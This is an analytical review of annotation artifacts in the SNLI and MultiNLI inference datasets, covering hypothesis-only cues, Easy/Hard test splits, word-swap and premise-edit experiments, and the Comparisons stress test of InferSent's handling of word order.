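A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that also appear in their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the labels are equally common, 8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 96%, of the pairs with this property are entailments. Workers probably wrote many of these hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

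When a hypothesis uses only words from the premise, accepting it is partly good reasoning, because dropping a detail usually preserves the truth. If a man in a red hat is running, then a man is running. But this clue fails when the order of the words changes. "A man bit a dog" uses only words from "a dog bit a man" but doesn't follow from it. The word "outdoors" in a hypothesis, by contrast, is a reason to accept it only if the premise is set outdoors.

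Measures of similarity between the two sentences predict the label fairly well, even without information about which words occur. One classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained in 2015 used only the difference in length between the sentences, counts of the words they share, and BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences they share. It labeled 50.4% of SNLI's test pairs correctly.

In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) counted three such clues in SNLI (word overlap, antonyms and negation) to see whether the training data could explain InferSent's errors on their own test sentences. For word overlap, they ranked all pairs by the number of shared words divided by the total number of words.

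| Pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 with the highest overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| 1,000 with the highest overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |

Contradictions are rare among the top 1,000 pairs, but the effect fades quickly. Of the next 9,000 pairs, 38% are entailments and 27% are contradictions. The top 10,000 pairs make up less than 2% of the dataset.

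The 2018 paper concludes that InferSent may have learned that high overlap predicts entailment. The follow-up, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), describes the rule more cautiously, as a bias against contradiction. The counts fit this description better, since neutral pairs also become more common as overlap rises.

Only half of the 1,000 pairs with the highest word overlap are entailments, compared with 96% of the pairs whose hypothesis adds no new words. The difference probably comes from how Dasgupta and colleagues measure overlap. If they divide the number of shared words by the total number in both sentences, a short hypothesis cut from a long premise gets a low score. The highest scores then go to near copies, including those in which a worker changed or added a word to make the caption false or uncertain.

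To find antonyms, Dasgupta and colleagues used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to look up the synonyms of each word in one sentence, and then the antonyms of those synonyms. They counted a pair if the other sentence contained any of these antonyms. Of these pairs, 61.2% were contradictions and 18.0% were entailments. In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a white t-shirt and the hypothesis a man in a black t-shirt. These contradict each other, because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. But the rule would also count "A tall man stands beside a short woman" and "A short woman stands beside a tall man", which mean the same thing.

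Dasgupta and colleagues counted pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" and found that 58.4% were contradictions. This is well below the 84% that Poliak and colleagues report for "no" in hypotheses. One reason may be that Dasgupta and colleagues counted negations in either sentence, and a negation in the premise does little to predict the label. They also left out "nobody" and "never".

### How solid are the figures for high-overlap pairs?

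Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the antonym and negation counts on pairs with high word overlap, because the paired sentences in their test share most of their words. The resulting percentages are based on far fewer pairs than a reader would assume from them.

The negation figures cover the top 10,000 pairs. In the overlap table, 24.8% of them (2,480) are contradictions, and 1.3% of those, about 32 pairs, contain a negation. Contradictions make up 60.0% of all the negated pairs, so there are only about 54 negated pairs altogether (32 / 0.60), and the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Negation still raises the chance of a contradiction well above the 24.8% for the subset as a whole. But the difference between 60.0% here and 58.4% in the full dataset is much too small to support the 2018 paper's claim that negation predicts contradiction even more strongly in this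 subset.

For antonyms, the 2018 paper doesn't give the size of the subset, and the 2019 paper gives it as the top 10,000. The published percentages don't fit that size. They are:

- Of the contradictions, 43.5% contain an antonym pair, and 28.9% of the pairs with antonyms are contradictions.
- Of the entailments, 8.7% contain an antonym pair, and 34.3% of the pairs with antonyms are entailments.

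Each line allows a separate calculation of how many pairs contain antonyms, and the two answers should agree.

| | Top 10,000 pairs | Top 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in the subset | 2,480 | 85 |
| Contradictions with antonyms (43.5%) | 1,079 | 37 |
| All pairs with antonyms (divide by 0.289) | 3,733 | 128 |
| Entailments in the subset | 3,950 | 508 |
| Entailments with antonyms (8.7%) | 344 | 44 |
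| All pairs with antonyms (divide by 0.343) | 1,002 | 129 |

The two totals agree to within rounding for the top 1,000 pairs but differ by a factor of almost four for the top 10,000. The antonym figures therefore almost certainly describe the top 1,000 pairs and are based on about 128 pairs with antonyms, of which 37 are contradictions.

Among high-overlap pairs with an antonym, 28.9% are contradictions, compared with only 8.5% of the top 1,000 pairs overall, so an antonym makes a contradiction more than three times as likely. The correction matters because a comparison with the 24.8% in the top 10,000 would have suggested that an antonym makes hardly any difference. Still, a model that answered "contradiction" for all of these high-overlap pairs with an antonym would be wrong about 71% of the time. The antonym rule works across SNLI as a whole but not among the near copies, which are the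 pairs most like the test sentences of Dasgupta and colleagues.

### How much is one clue worth?

A clue can be very reliable and still add little to a model's accuracy, because most pairs don't contain it. Take a program that guesses at random except when it sees a given clue, and then always gives the label that the clue favours. Its gain over random guessing is

gain = share of pairs with the clue × (share of those with the favoured label − 1/3).

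The share of pairs that contain a negation can be calculated from the published figures. Contradictions are a third of the dataset and 3.3% of them contain a negation, so 1.1% of all pairs are contradictions with a negation. These are 58.4% of all pairs with a negation, so about 1.9% of pairs contain one (1.1 / 0.584). The gain over the one-third base rate is 1.9% × (0.584 − 0.333), or roughly half a percentage point. Antonyms occur in 12.2% of contradictions, and the same calculation shows that they occur in about 6.6% of all pairs and give a gain of just under two points.

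| Clue | Favoured label | Pairs with the clue | Share with the favoured label | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis uses only premise words | entailment | 3.1% | 96% | 1.9 |
| Antonym across the pair | contradiction | 6.6% | 61% | 1.9 |
| "Sleeping" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 1.2% | 88% | 0.7 |
| "No", "not" or "n't" in the pair | contradiction | 1.9% | 58% | 0.5 |
| "Nobody is" or "nobody has" | contradiction | 0.4% | 100% | 0.3 |

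The row for "sleeping" is approximate because it combines the word's frequency in the training data with the share that Poliak and colleagues found in their smaller count. The five gains add up to about five points, which would raise a random guesser's accuracy from 33% to between 38% and 39%. A hypothesis-only classifier gets about two thirds of the pairs right, so it must be using many more clues than these. Gururangan and colleagues had similarly concluded from their word list that workers must have used many different routines, since even the most informative words are infrequent.

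Liu and colleagues measured how many hypotheses contain such clues. They collected every pattern that occurs in at least 50 training pairs and appears with one label more than a chosen percentage of the time, then removed every pair whose hypothesis contained at least one of these patterns. With the threshold at 80%, 67.4% of the training data remained, so about a third of the hypotheses contain at least one strong clue. Lowering the threshold to 70% left 43.8% of the data, 60% left 19.8%, and 50% left 4.0%.

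The last figure somewhat overstates the problem. A pattern that occurs only 50 times and has no real connection to any label will still have more than half of its occurrences under one label about 2% of the time, and there are a great many patterns to try. A clue can also point to the wrong label. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a hypothesis about a gentleman with "no chest hair" who wrangles "his way" through a toilet seat. "No" points to contradiction 82.7% of the time and "his way" to neutral 82.4% of the time, but the correct label here is entailment.

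The clues are right often enough to be useful, though. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network that received only the patterns above the 50% threshold. It labelled 60.2% of SNLI's test pairs correctly when the patterns were single words, and 64.4% when they were up to three words long. FastText, which received every word of the hypothesis, reached 67.2% in the same comparison.

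## Do models that read both sentences rely on these cues?

A model that reads both sentences might use the clues in the hypothesis, or it might compare the sentences as intended, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which. Researchers now take this distinction for granted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on automated judges of AI agents' mistakes, notes in passing that when a model does well with only part of the input (a partial-input baseline), this shows that the data contains a clue but doesn't prove that other models rely on it. Researchers need to experiment on those models directly to find out whether they use the clues.

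### The Easy and Hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set in two. The pairs that their fastText classifier labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone became the Easy subset, and the rest became the Hard subset. In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) count 3,261 Hard pairs out of 9,824, with about a third from each label.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained DAM, ESIM and DIIN on the ordinary training data and scored them on each subset. DIIN is an aligning model that Gong and colleagues introduced in 2017. The MultiNLI figures are for genres that appear in the training data.

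| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI Easy | MultiNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that models that read both sentences "rely heavily" on artifacts in the hypothesis, and that most of their success comes from Easy pairs. The second point follows mostly from the size of the Easy subset. Easy pairs make up two thirds of the test set, so a model equally accurate on both subsets would get two thirds of its correct answers from them. For DAM the share is 73%. The errors are more revealing, since the Hard third of the test set accounts for about two thirds of DAM's mistakes.

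But the Hard scores are also evidence that these models use the premise. FastText scores zero on Hard pairs by construction. A stronger hypothesis-only classifier would do better, but still fall well short of DAM's 69.4% on those pairs. BERT labels 70.1% of all test pairs correctly without the premise, so even if it got only 90% of the Easy pairs right, it would get just 30% of the Hard ones. Most of DAM's score on Hard pairs therefore has to come from reading the premise.

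A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a model might depend on the clues. Suppose it draws its own inference for most pairs, with the same accuracy a in both subsets, and falls back on fastText's answer for the remaining share r. The fallback is always right on Easy pairs and always wrong on Hard ones, so

Easy = (1 − r)a + r, and Hard = (1 − r)a.

The share r is then the difference between the two scores, which is 23% of pairs for DAM and 21% for ESIM and DIIN. On MultiNLI it is between 23% and 30%. This estimate is too high if Hard pairs are also more difficult for other reasons, and too low if the models use clues that fastText misses. Some evidence supports both possibilities.

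### Are Hard pairs ambiguous or mislabelled?

Doubtful labels would lower a model's score whether or not it used clues, and they may be more common among Hard pairs. Validators outvoted the author's label for about 7% of the SNLI pairs they checked. The hypothesis in such a pair still has wording typical of the label its author was writing for, so fastText will tend to get the pair wrong, which makes it Hard. If fastText predicts the author's label for two thirds of these pairs, in line with its usual accuracy, they make up about one in seven Hard pairs.

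These disputed pairs can explain only part of the gap. Even if DAM got all of them wrong, its score of 69.4% on Hard pairs would mean that it got about 81% of the others right, well below its 92.4% on Easy pairs.

Vu and colleagues checked 527 test pairs by hand, 176 of them Hard. They rejected the gold label for 7% of entailments, 16% of contradictions and 2% of neutral pairs in the whole sample, and for 6%, 10% and 1% among the Hard pairs. Plain mislabelling therefore doesn't seem to be more common among Hard pairs, but the Hard percentages rest on only about ten rejected pairs. When the annotators disagreed, Vu and colleagues followed the majority of SNLI's original five votes, so they would rarely have rejected a pair that was merely ambiguous.

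Several later studies link difficulty to doubtful labels. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a filter called AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on a larger model's internal representation of each pair and removes the pairs that these classifiers label most reliably. Human annotators agreed less about the remaining SNLI and MultiNLI pairs when the model used for filtering was stronger. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) found that the SNLI training pairs its model couldn't learn often had a wrong label or no clear answer. In *MERGE* (2025), every model tested got the same 30 SNLI and MultiNLI problems wrong, and annotators had disagreed widely about 66% of them.

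Models that could read both sentences got all of these pairs wrong. A pair counts as Hard if fastText gets it wrong without the premise, and DAM gets most Hard pairs right, so the Hard subset is probably much less ambiguous than the sets in these studies. Even AFLite leaves many pairs that people can judge. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that AFLite cut model accuracy on SNLI from 92% to 62%, while human performance "still remains high".

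### Clues that remain in the Hard subset

A model can also get Hard pairs right by using clues that fastText can't detect. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that their Hard pairs may contain artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no", for example, would leave "no" only in entailment and neutral pairs, making it a clue against contradiction.

Feng and colleagues built a code-word version of SNLI in which a model that reads both sentences can get every Hard pair right without any inference. Their last-noun experiment on the real SNLI is harder to interpret. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, solved 15% of the pairs that BERT got wrong from the hypothesis alone. Feng and colleagues count the noun as an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That seems right for "camera" and a crying boy. But the last noun is sometimes the place or object that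 the hypothesis gets wrong, and using it then involves a little inference, so the 15% probably includes some legitimate successes. On the other hand, the experiment used only one noun, and the rest of the premise may contain other clues.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, among SNLI's entailments, BERT had the most difficulty with those that share no words with the premise, while contradictions with no shared words were the easiest of their class. A model would produce this pattern if it treated low word overlap, another clue that depends on both sentences, as a sign of contradiction. But an entailment expressed entirely in different words is also harder to recognise, so the pattern alone doesn't show that BERT relies on overlap.

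DAM's 69.4% accuracy on Hard pairs overstates how often it draws the right inference if models use such clues, and understates it if some of the labels are doubtful. Splitting the test set can't separate these effects, so researchers began changing the sentences and checking how the models' answers changed.

### Testing a word on its own

Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. They entered a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other blank. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's confidence in that label more than weakly linked words did, by an average of 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction.

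ALBERT had therefore learned the associations, including those of common words such as "for" and "there", but it is less clear how much they affect its answers on complete pairs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on full pairs may behave strangely on a partial input simply because it has never seen one.

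### Swapping a word between the two sentences

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) kept the sentences complete and swapped one word of the premise with a related word of the hypothesis. They tested DAM, ESIM and a simpler conditional encoder, which uses one LSTM to read the premise and another to read the hypothesis in light of the premise.

Some of the swaps involved antonyms. A soccer game at sunset contradicts a basketball game at sunrise, and it still does if "sunset" and "sunrise" change places. Other swaps involved a word and its hypernym, a more general term. If a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, then a pair of siblings are on a bridge. After the swap, the girl hugs her brother on a bridge, and the siblings may or may not be on a footbridge, so the label changes from entailment to neutral. The researchers labelled the swapped hypernym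 pairs by hand and discarded any that made no sense.

They ran each swap in two conditions. In the in-situ condition, they left the rest of both sentences unchanged. In the ex-situ condition, they first copied one sentence into both positions, so the premise and hypothesis differed only in the target word. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap.

| Words swapped | Condition | ESIM | DAM | Conditional encoder |
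|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | in situ | 97.0% → 93.3% | 94.6% → 94.6% | 82.0% → 73.2% |
| Antonyms | ex situ | 95.3% → 93.3% | 95.8% → 92.9% | 50.8% → 48.0% |
| Hypernyms | in situ | 89.8% → 64.8% | 81.9% → 69.1% | 82.8% → 54.3% |
| Hypernyms | ex situ | 77.1% → 57.6% | 84.9% → 78.8% | 74.2% → 53.4% |

The study looks for three influences on these results. One is **insensitivity**, a model's tendency to keep its original answer after the swap, which explains most of the accuracy lost on in-situ hypernym swaps. About 42% of those swaps change the label, and on these pairs ESIM scores 31.5%, which is worse than guessing, while DAM scores 50.9% and the conditional encoder 27.1%. ESIM's overall score of 64.8% implies an accuracy of about 89% on the pairs whose label stays the same, almost exactly what it was before the swap.

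Insensitivity can also make a model look better than it is. An antonym swap doesn't change the contradiction label, so a model that is insensitive to the swap still gets the right answer. To test for this, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues replaced one antonym with a word close in meaning to the other. "A young mother sits down" contradicts a premise about an elderly woman on a bench, but "An aged mother sits down" is neutral. In one set of such changes, ESIM correctly labeled 55.4% of the pairs whose label had changed, and in 100 of its 131 errors it repeated its earlier answer.

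**Unseen pairs** are word pairs that never occur in that order in the training data, such as "sunrise" in a premise with "sunset" in the hypothesis. After the in-situ antonym swap, DAM got 98% of the familiar pairs right but only 20 of the 40 unseen ones. The order shouldn't matter, because sunrise and sunset exclude each other either way. With hypernyms, unseen pairs caused no extra errors. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that pretrained word vectors carry information about which words are more general, but are less help in recognising antonyms.

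**Polarity** here means the label that a word pair most often has in training. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this cue, because one of the words is in the premise. After the in-situ antonym swap, DAM was right on 64% of the pairs whose polarity didn't match their label, compared with 98.5% of those whose polarity was contradiction. However, the first group's 69 pairs include the 40 that were not seen in training and so have no polarity. Without them, DAM got 24 of 29 right (83%), which still suggests that polarity has an effect, but a much smaller one.

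The hypernym result is the study's strongest evidence that these models can fail at inference while scoring well on SNLI. It is weaker evidence that clues in the wording cause the failure. A swap leaves most of the hypothesis unchanged, so a model that relied on those clues would keep its original answer. But the original pairs all come from SNLI's training set, and a model that had partly memorised them would keep its answer too. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues themselves compare the behaviour to looking up the most similar training example. DAM's results fit either explanation, since its accuracy on hypernym pairs with a changed label rises from 50.9% in situ to 78.3% ex situ, where the sentences are less like its training data. Repeating the swaps on test pairs would help distinguish the two causes.

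### Exchanging the sentences

Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, swapped the premise and hypothesis. If the premise rules out the hypothesis, the hypothesis also rules out the premise, so a model that recognises contradictions should do about as well after the swap, whereas a model that looks for "nobody" or "sleeping" in the hypothesis will no longer find those words there.

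ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 86.1% to 70.1%, and InferSent's from 85.9% to 68.2%. A version of ESIM with added information about antonyms and other word relations lost only five points. All three remained far above chance. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input, because captions are much longer than the hypotheses the models were trained on.

ESIM's accuracy also fell from 80.1% to 72.0% on neutral pairs, but this is hard to interpret because reversing a neutral pair can change its correct label. For example, "A man is outside" is neutral towards "A tall man is outside", but the second sentence entails the first.

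### Changing only the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypothesis fixed and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. They started from SNLI test pairs that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these are the pairs most likely to contain cues. In one pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says she is riding her ox in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. One researcher wrote 50 edits for each of the six possible label changes, 300 in all, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended labels.

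They then tested a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |

A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answers as before the edits, and any that had been right would now be wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73%. A bag-of-words model that read both sentences scored only 16%, so the edits hadn't introduced simple new word clues, although the choice of starting pairs made a low score likely for that model.

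This refutes the idea that training on data full of artifacts prevents a model from using the premise, but the artifacts may still influence it. RoBERTa scored 18 points lower on the edited pairs than on the original test set, where it scored 91%, and it often stuck with "neutral" when the new premise made the hypothesis true. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain an invented detail, such as a motive, and a model that had learned to treat these details as a sign of neutrality would make this error. The 42% is based on 50 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about 14 points, but it is clearly below the other five. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its title. It concludes that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that full models might neglect the premise, but doesn't prove that they do.

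Elazar and colleagues reached a less reassuring result with a test that needs no handwritten edits. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The sentences should then be unrelated, so the model should switch to "neutral". They left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the 50 random pairs they inspected. Under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same scene, a premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about someone hiking with a big bag.

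On MultiNLI, where "neutral" was correct for all 50 inspected pairs, twelve pretrained models changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time. Without the lowest-scoring model, which had hardly learned the task, the range was 64% to 82%. On the older RTE data, where the only labels are entailment and non-entailment, the figures were 97% to 100%.

A model that keeps its answer hasn't always ignored the premise, though. MultiNLI's workers wrote their neutral hypotheses to go with a given premise, so the models saw few completely unrelated pairs labelled neutral, and may have learned to call such pairs contradictions. Two further results favour this explanation. In five of the six model families, the larger version changed its answer less often than the smaller one, even though it was more accurate on MultiNLI. And when Elazar and colleagues added random pairs labelled neutral to the training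 data of one model, T5-large, its score on the test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no change in its ordinary accuracy.

The same study compared the strength of the cues with the models' behaviour across tasks. On three question-answering datasets, models given only part of the input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, a larger margin than on MultiNLI. Yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the researchers replaced part of it.

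## Can a model trained on SNLI use word order? The Comparisons dataset

A model can use the premise and still ignore the order of its words. The tests described so far would not reveal this, because they all change which words each sentence contains. But the meaning of a sentence also depends on how its words are combined, a property linguists call compositionality.

In 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues built the Comparisons dataset to find out how much InferSent had learned about word order from SNLI. It is a stress test, a test set that separates models that draw an inference from models that follow a particular heuristic. In 2019, they added tests on unfamiliar words and on phrases that had appeared in only one kind of sentence pair during training.

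### Three kinds of comparison

The basic premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", as in "The woman is more cheerful than the man". The dataset has three types of hypothesis, each with an entailed and a contradictory version.

| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman |
| More/less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man |
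| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words and differ only in the positions of the man and the woman. The correct labels don't depend on what X, Y and Z mean. Someone who hears that Anne is more boffy than Bob can conclude that Bob is less boffy than Anne without knowing what "boffy" means.

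A program generated 14,670 pairs of each type, half entailments and half contradictions. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the vocabulary to SNLI's, so that only a few words, such as "than", "more", "less" and "not", differ in frequency by more than one percentage point. These words all occur in SNLI's training data too, so unknown words can't explain a low score. The unfamiliar type of sentence could still partly explain it, since photo captions seldom compare people this way.

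### Why a bag-of-words model can't score above 50%

Suppose a bag-of-words model reads the premise about the cheerful woman and then the two more/less hypotheses. Both hypotheses give the model exactly the same input, so it must give them the same label:

- If it answers "entailment", it is right about the first and wrong about the second.
- If it answers "contradiction", it is wrong about the first and right about the second.
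- If it answers "neutral", it is wrong about both.

It therefore never gets more than one of the two right. If n is the share of pairs that it labels neutral, its accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − n) / 2.

The 50% ceiling applies to every model that ignores word order, whatever its size or training data. That includes the basic version of DAM, which scores 86.3% on SNLI.

For comparison with InferSent, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a model that averages the word vectors of each sentence and passes the two averages to a small neural network.

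| Test set | Averaged word vectors | InferSent |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 53.99% | 84.84% |
| Comparisons, same words | 50.00% | 50.37% |
| Comparisons, more/less | 30.24% | 50.35% |
| Comparisons, not | 48.98% | 45.24% |

The formula above implies that the averaging model answered "neutral" for about 40% of the more/less pairs, 2% of the "not" pairs and none of the same-word pairs.

Researchers had often treated a score above an averaging baseline as proof that a sentence encoder represents how words combine. Dasgupta and colleagues object that averaging also loses information about the words themselves, so a model can beat the baseline just by keeping more of that information. On the more/less pairs, a program that always answers "contradiction" without reading the sentences scores 50%, 20 points above the averaging model. A high score on SNLI isn't proof either, since DAM slightly outscores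 InferSent there without using word order.

### How InferSent answered

InferSent reads the words in order, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it, yet it barely exceeds 50% on two of the three types and falls below it on the third. On the same-word pairs, it got about 54 more right than the 7,335 that a bag-of-words model could reach. A bag-of-words model can't exceed that number even by luck, so this small excess means that InferSent sometimes gave different labels to two hypotheses with the same words. Its sentence vectors carry some information about order, but the classifier barely benefits from it.

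InferSent is only one model, but *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, also from 2018, tested several existing NLI models on pairs generated from SNLI and found that they mostly failed to account for how word order affects meaning.

InferSent's errors are far from random. It labelled almost all the same-word pairs as entailments and almost all the more/less pairs as contradictions, and it mostly chose "contradiction" for the "not" pairs too. Dasgupta and colleagues explain these answers with three heuristics:

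- If the sentences share most of their words, the pair is probably not a contradiction.
- If the sentences contain words with opposite meanings, such as "more" and "less", it probably is.
- If only one of the sentences contains a negation, it probably is.

These rules don't explain why the "not" pairs came out below 50%. On these pairs, InferSent answered "entailment" more often for the contradictory hypotheses than for the entailed ones, a difference far too large to be chance. The contradictory hypothesis, "The woman is not more cheerful than the man", mentions the woman and the man in the same order as the premise, while the entailed one reverses them. Dasgupta and colleagues tentatively suggest a fourth rule, that a change in word order counts against entailment. This rule favors the wrong answer on every "not" pair. It always gives the right answer on the same-word pairs, so a model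 that used it there would appear to understand comparisons.

### Did InferSent learn these rules from SNLI?

Dasgupta and colleagues draw on ecological rationality, a theory from psychology that says a simple rule of thumb can work almost as well as a full analysis in an environment with the right regularities, but may fail badly outside it. InferSent starts with word vectors but has no information about inference, so its environment is its training data. A rule is "ecologically valid" if it predicts the labels in that data.

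Their counts of overlap, antonyms and negation in SNLI, covered earlier, show that all three rules have some validity. The evidence is strongest for overlap, because contradictions are rare among the SNLI pairs with the highest word overlap, and the same-word comparisons closely resemble those pairs.

The antonym rule is harder to trace to the data, because a more/less pair is a near copy with one word replaced by its opposite, and the rule usually fails among SNLI's near copies. InferSent would have had to learn the rule from the dataset as a whole and then misapply it to near copies. This is possible, since most SNLI pairs have much less overlap, but the counts don't establish that InferSent did this.

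The rules also conflict on more/less pairs. Their high overlap should count against contradiction, while the antonym should count in favour. InferSent's answers agree with the antonym rule, but the counts give no way to predict which rule would prevail. Dasgupta and colleagues formulated each rule after seeing the errors it explains. A stricter test would remove the antonym pairs from SNLI, retrain InferSent and check whether it still labels the more/less pairs as contradictions. They instead added new data, which tests whether InferSent can learn the correct rules but not where it got the wrong ones.

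### Training on comparisons

Dasgupta and colleagues used about 40,000 of the comparisons for training, or 7% of the size of SNLI's training set, and kept 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The three sets share no sentence pairs, but they use the same nouns and adjectives in different combinations.

They tried two methods. In the first, they took the InferSent model they had already trained on SNLI and fine-tuned it on comparisons alone. In the second, they trained a network from scratch on a mix of comparisons and SNLI pairs.

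| Training data | Comparisons test | SNLI test |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 45.36% | 84.84% |
| SNLI, then comparisons | 99.8% | 56.37% |
| SNLI and comparisons mixed | 99.55% or 100% | 84.96% |

InferSent learned the comparisons through fine-tuning, but its accuracy on SNLI fell by 28 points. Mixed training avoided this drop. Both versions of the paper report the mixed model's accuracy on the comparisons as 99.55% in the text and 100% in the table. The difference is nine of the 2,000 test pairs and doesn't affect the conclusion.

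The 2018 paper concludes that InferSent failed mainly because shortcuts work on its training data, "not because of shortcomings in the model itself". The mixed model is good evidence that the network can learn both tasks. Learning to handle comparisons raised its SNLI score by 0.12 points, or about 12 pairs out of nearly 10,000, so SNLI's test can't distinguish a model that gets comparisons right from one that gets half of them wrong.

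However, a near-perfect score on these comparisons is weaker evidence of compositionality than it looks. A model can get every label right by checking whether the hypothesis starts with the same noun phrase as the premise, and whether exactly one of the sentences contains "less" or "not". If neither or both contain one of those words, the same first noun phrase means entailment and a different one means contradiction. If exactly one does, the labels are reversed. A model could learn this rule without learning what "more" means. The rule does require word order, which InferSent had not learned to use properly from SNLI alone, but it works only for sentences with this structure.

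### Unseen nouns and misplaced adjectives

If the mixed model has learned a general rule, the rule should also work for an X and Z that it has never seen. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new pairs of each type for each of three kinds of noun phrase:

- **Held-out nouns** have a GloVe vector but occur in neither SNLI nor the comparisons used for training. The mixed model scored 82.0%.
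- **Invented words** are lists of 300 random numbers that take the place of a word vector. The score was 83.2%.
- **Long noun phrases**, such as "the grumpy man in front of us", replace the short ones like "the man" used in training. The score was 84.9%.

InferSent without the extra training scored about 48% on the first two. The mixed model clearly applies much of what it learned to new nouns. But it still gets roughly one pair in six wrong, compared with almost none when the nouns are familiar, whereas a person who understood the rule would do equally well on both.

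Next, the researchers put adjectives in place of the nouns, as in "The punctual is more cheerful than the man". The model had seen all the adjectives in SNLI, but never in that position. Its score dropped to 49.3%, no better than that of a model that ignores word order. Dasgupta and colleagues compare this to the way people apply a rule only to words of the right grammatical class, and they argue that such sentence pairs have no clear right answer.

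The result for invented words casts doubt on this explanation. The model received each invented word as a list of random numbers, which belongs to no grammatical class, yet it handled these words almost as well as long noun phrases. Perhaps the model did worse on adjectives because it had already learned to expect them elsewhere in the sentence.

### Phrases seen in only one kind of pair

Dasgupta and colleagues ran another experiment to test more carefully whether earlier experience with a phrase can interfere. They created 920 long noun phrases and randomly split them into two groups of 460. They used only the same-word and more/less comparisons, and fine-tuned three copies of InferSent on 10,000 pairs each.

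The training data for all three copies included the first group of phrases in both types of comparison. The second group was absent from one copy's training data, appeared only in more/less pairs in another's, and appeared only in same-word pairs in the third's. The table gives the copies' accuracy on new pairs.

| Test pairs | Second group never seen | Seen only in more/less pairs | Seen only in same-word pairs |
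|---|---|---|---|
| First group, both types | 97.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Second group, more/less | 95.7% | 99.7% | 61.2% |
| Second group, same words | 95.8% | 67.7% | 99.96% |

The copy that had never seen the second group got about 96% of those pairs right. This is better than the 84.9% for long phrases in the earlier test, probably because the training data now contained long phrases too. But a copy that had seen the phrases in one type of comparison scored only 61% or 68% on the other type, much worse than the copy that had never seen them.

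The recipe above suggests how this could happen. An unchanged first noun phrase means entailment in same-word pairs and contradiction in more/less pairs. A model therefore has to distinguish the two types, and the reliable sign is whether exactly one sentence contains "less". In this experiment, a phrase from the second group was also a perfect sign of the type during training. A model that relied on the phrase would apply the wrong rule when the type changed and get every label backwards. If all the errors arose this way, the model used the wrong rule for about a third of the same-word pairs and two fifths of the more/less pairs. The researchers had in effect planted an artifact, and InferSent used it even though the same sentences contained a better clue.

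Dasgupta and colleagues compare the effect to belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "Candy is more nutritious than broccoli" entails "Broccoli is less nutritious than candy", but people may hesitate to accept the inference because the conclusion is false.

The comparison with human belief bias is loose, because the experiment varied only the type of pair in which a phrase appeared and had nothing to do with whether a conclusion was true. Dasgupta and colleagues also acknowledge that belief bias appears mostly in children and in adults under time pressure, and that people can overcome it by thinking more slowly.

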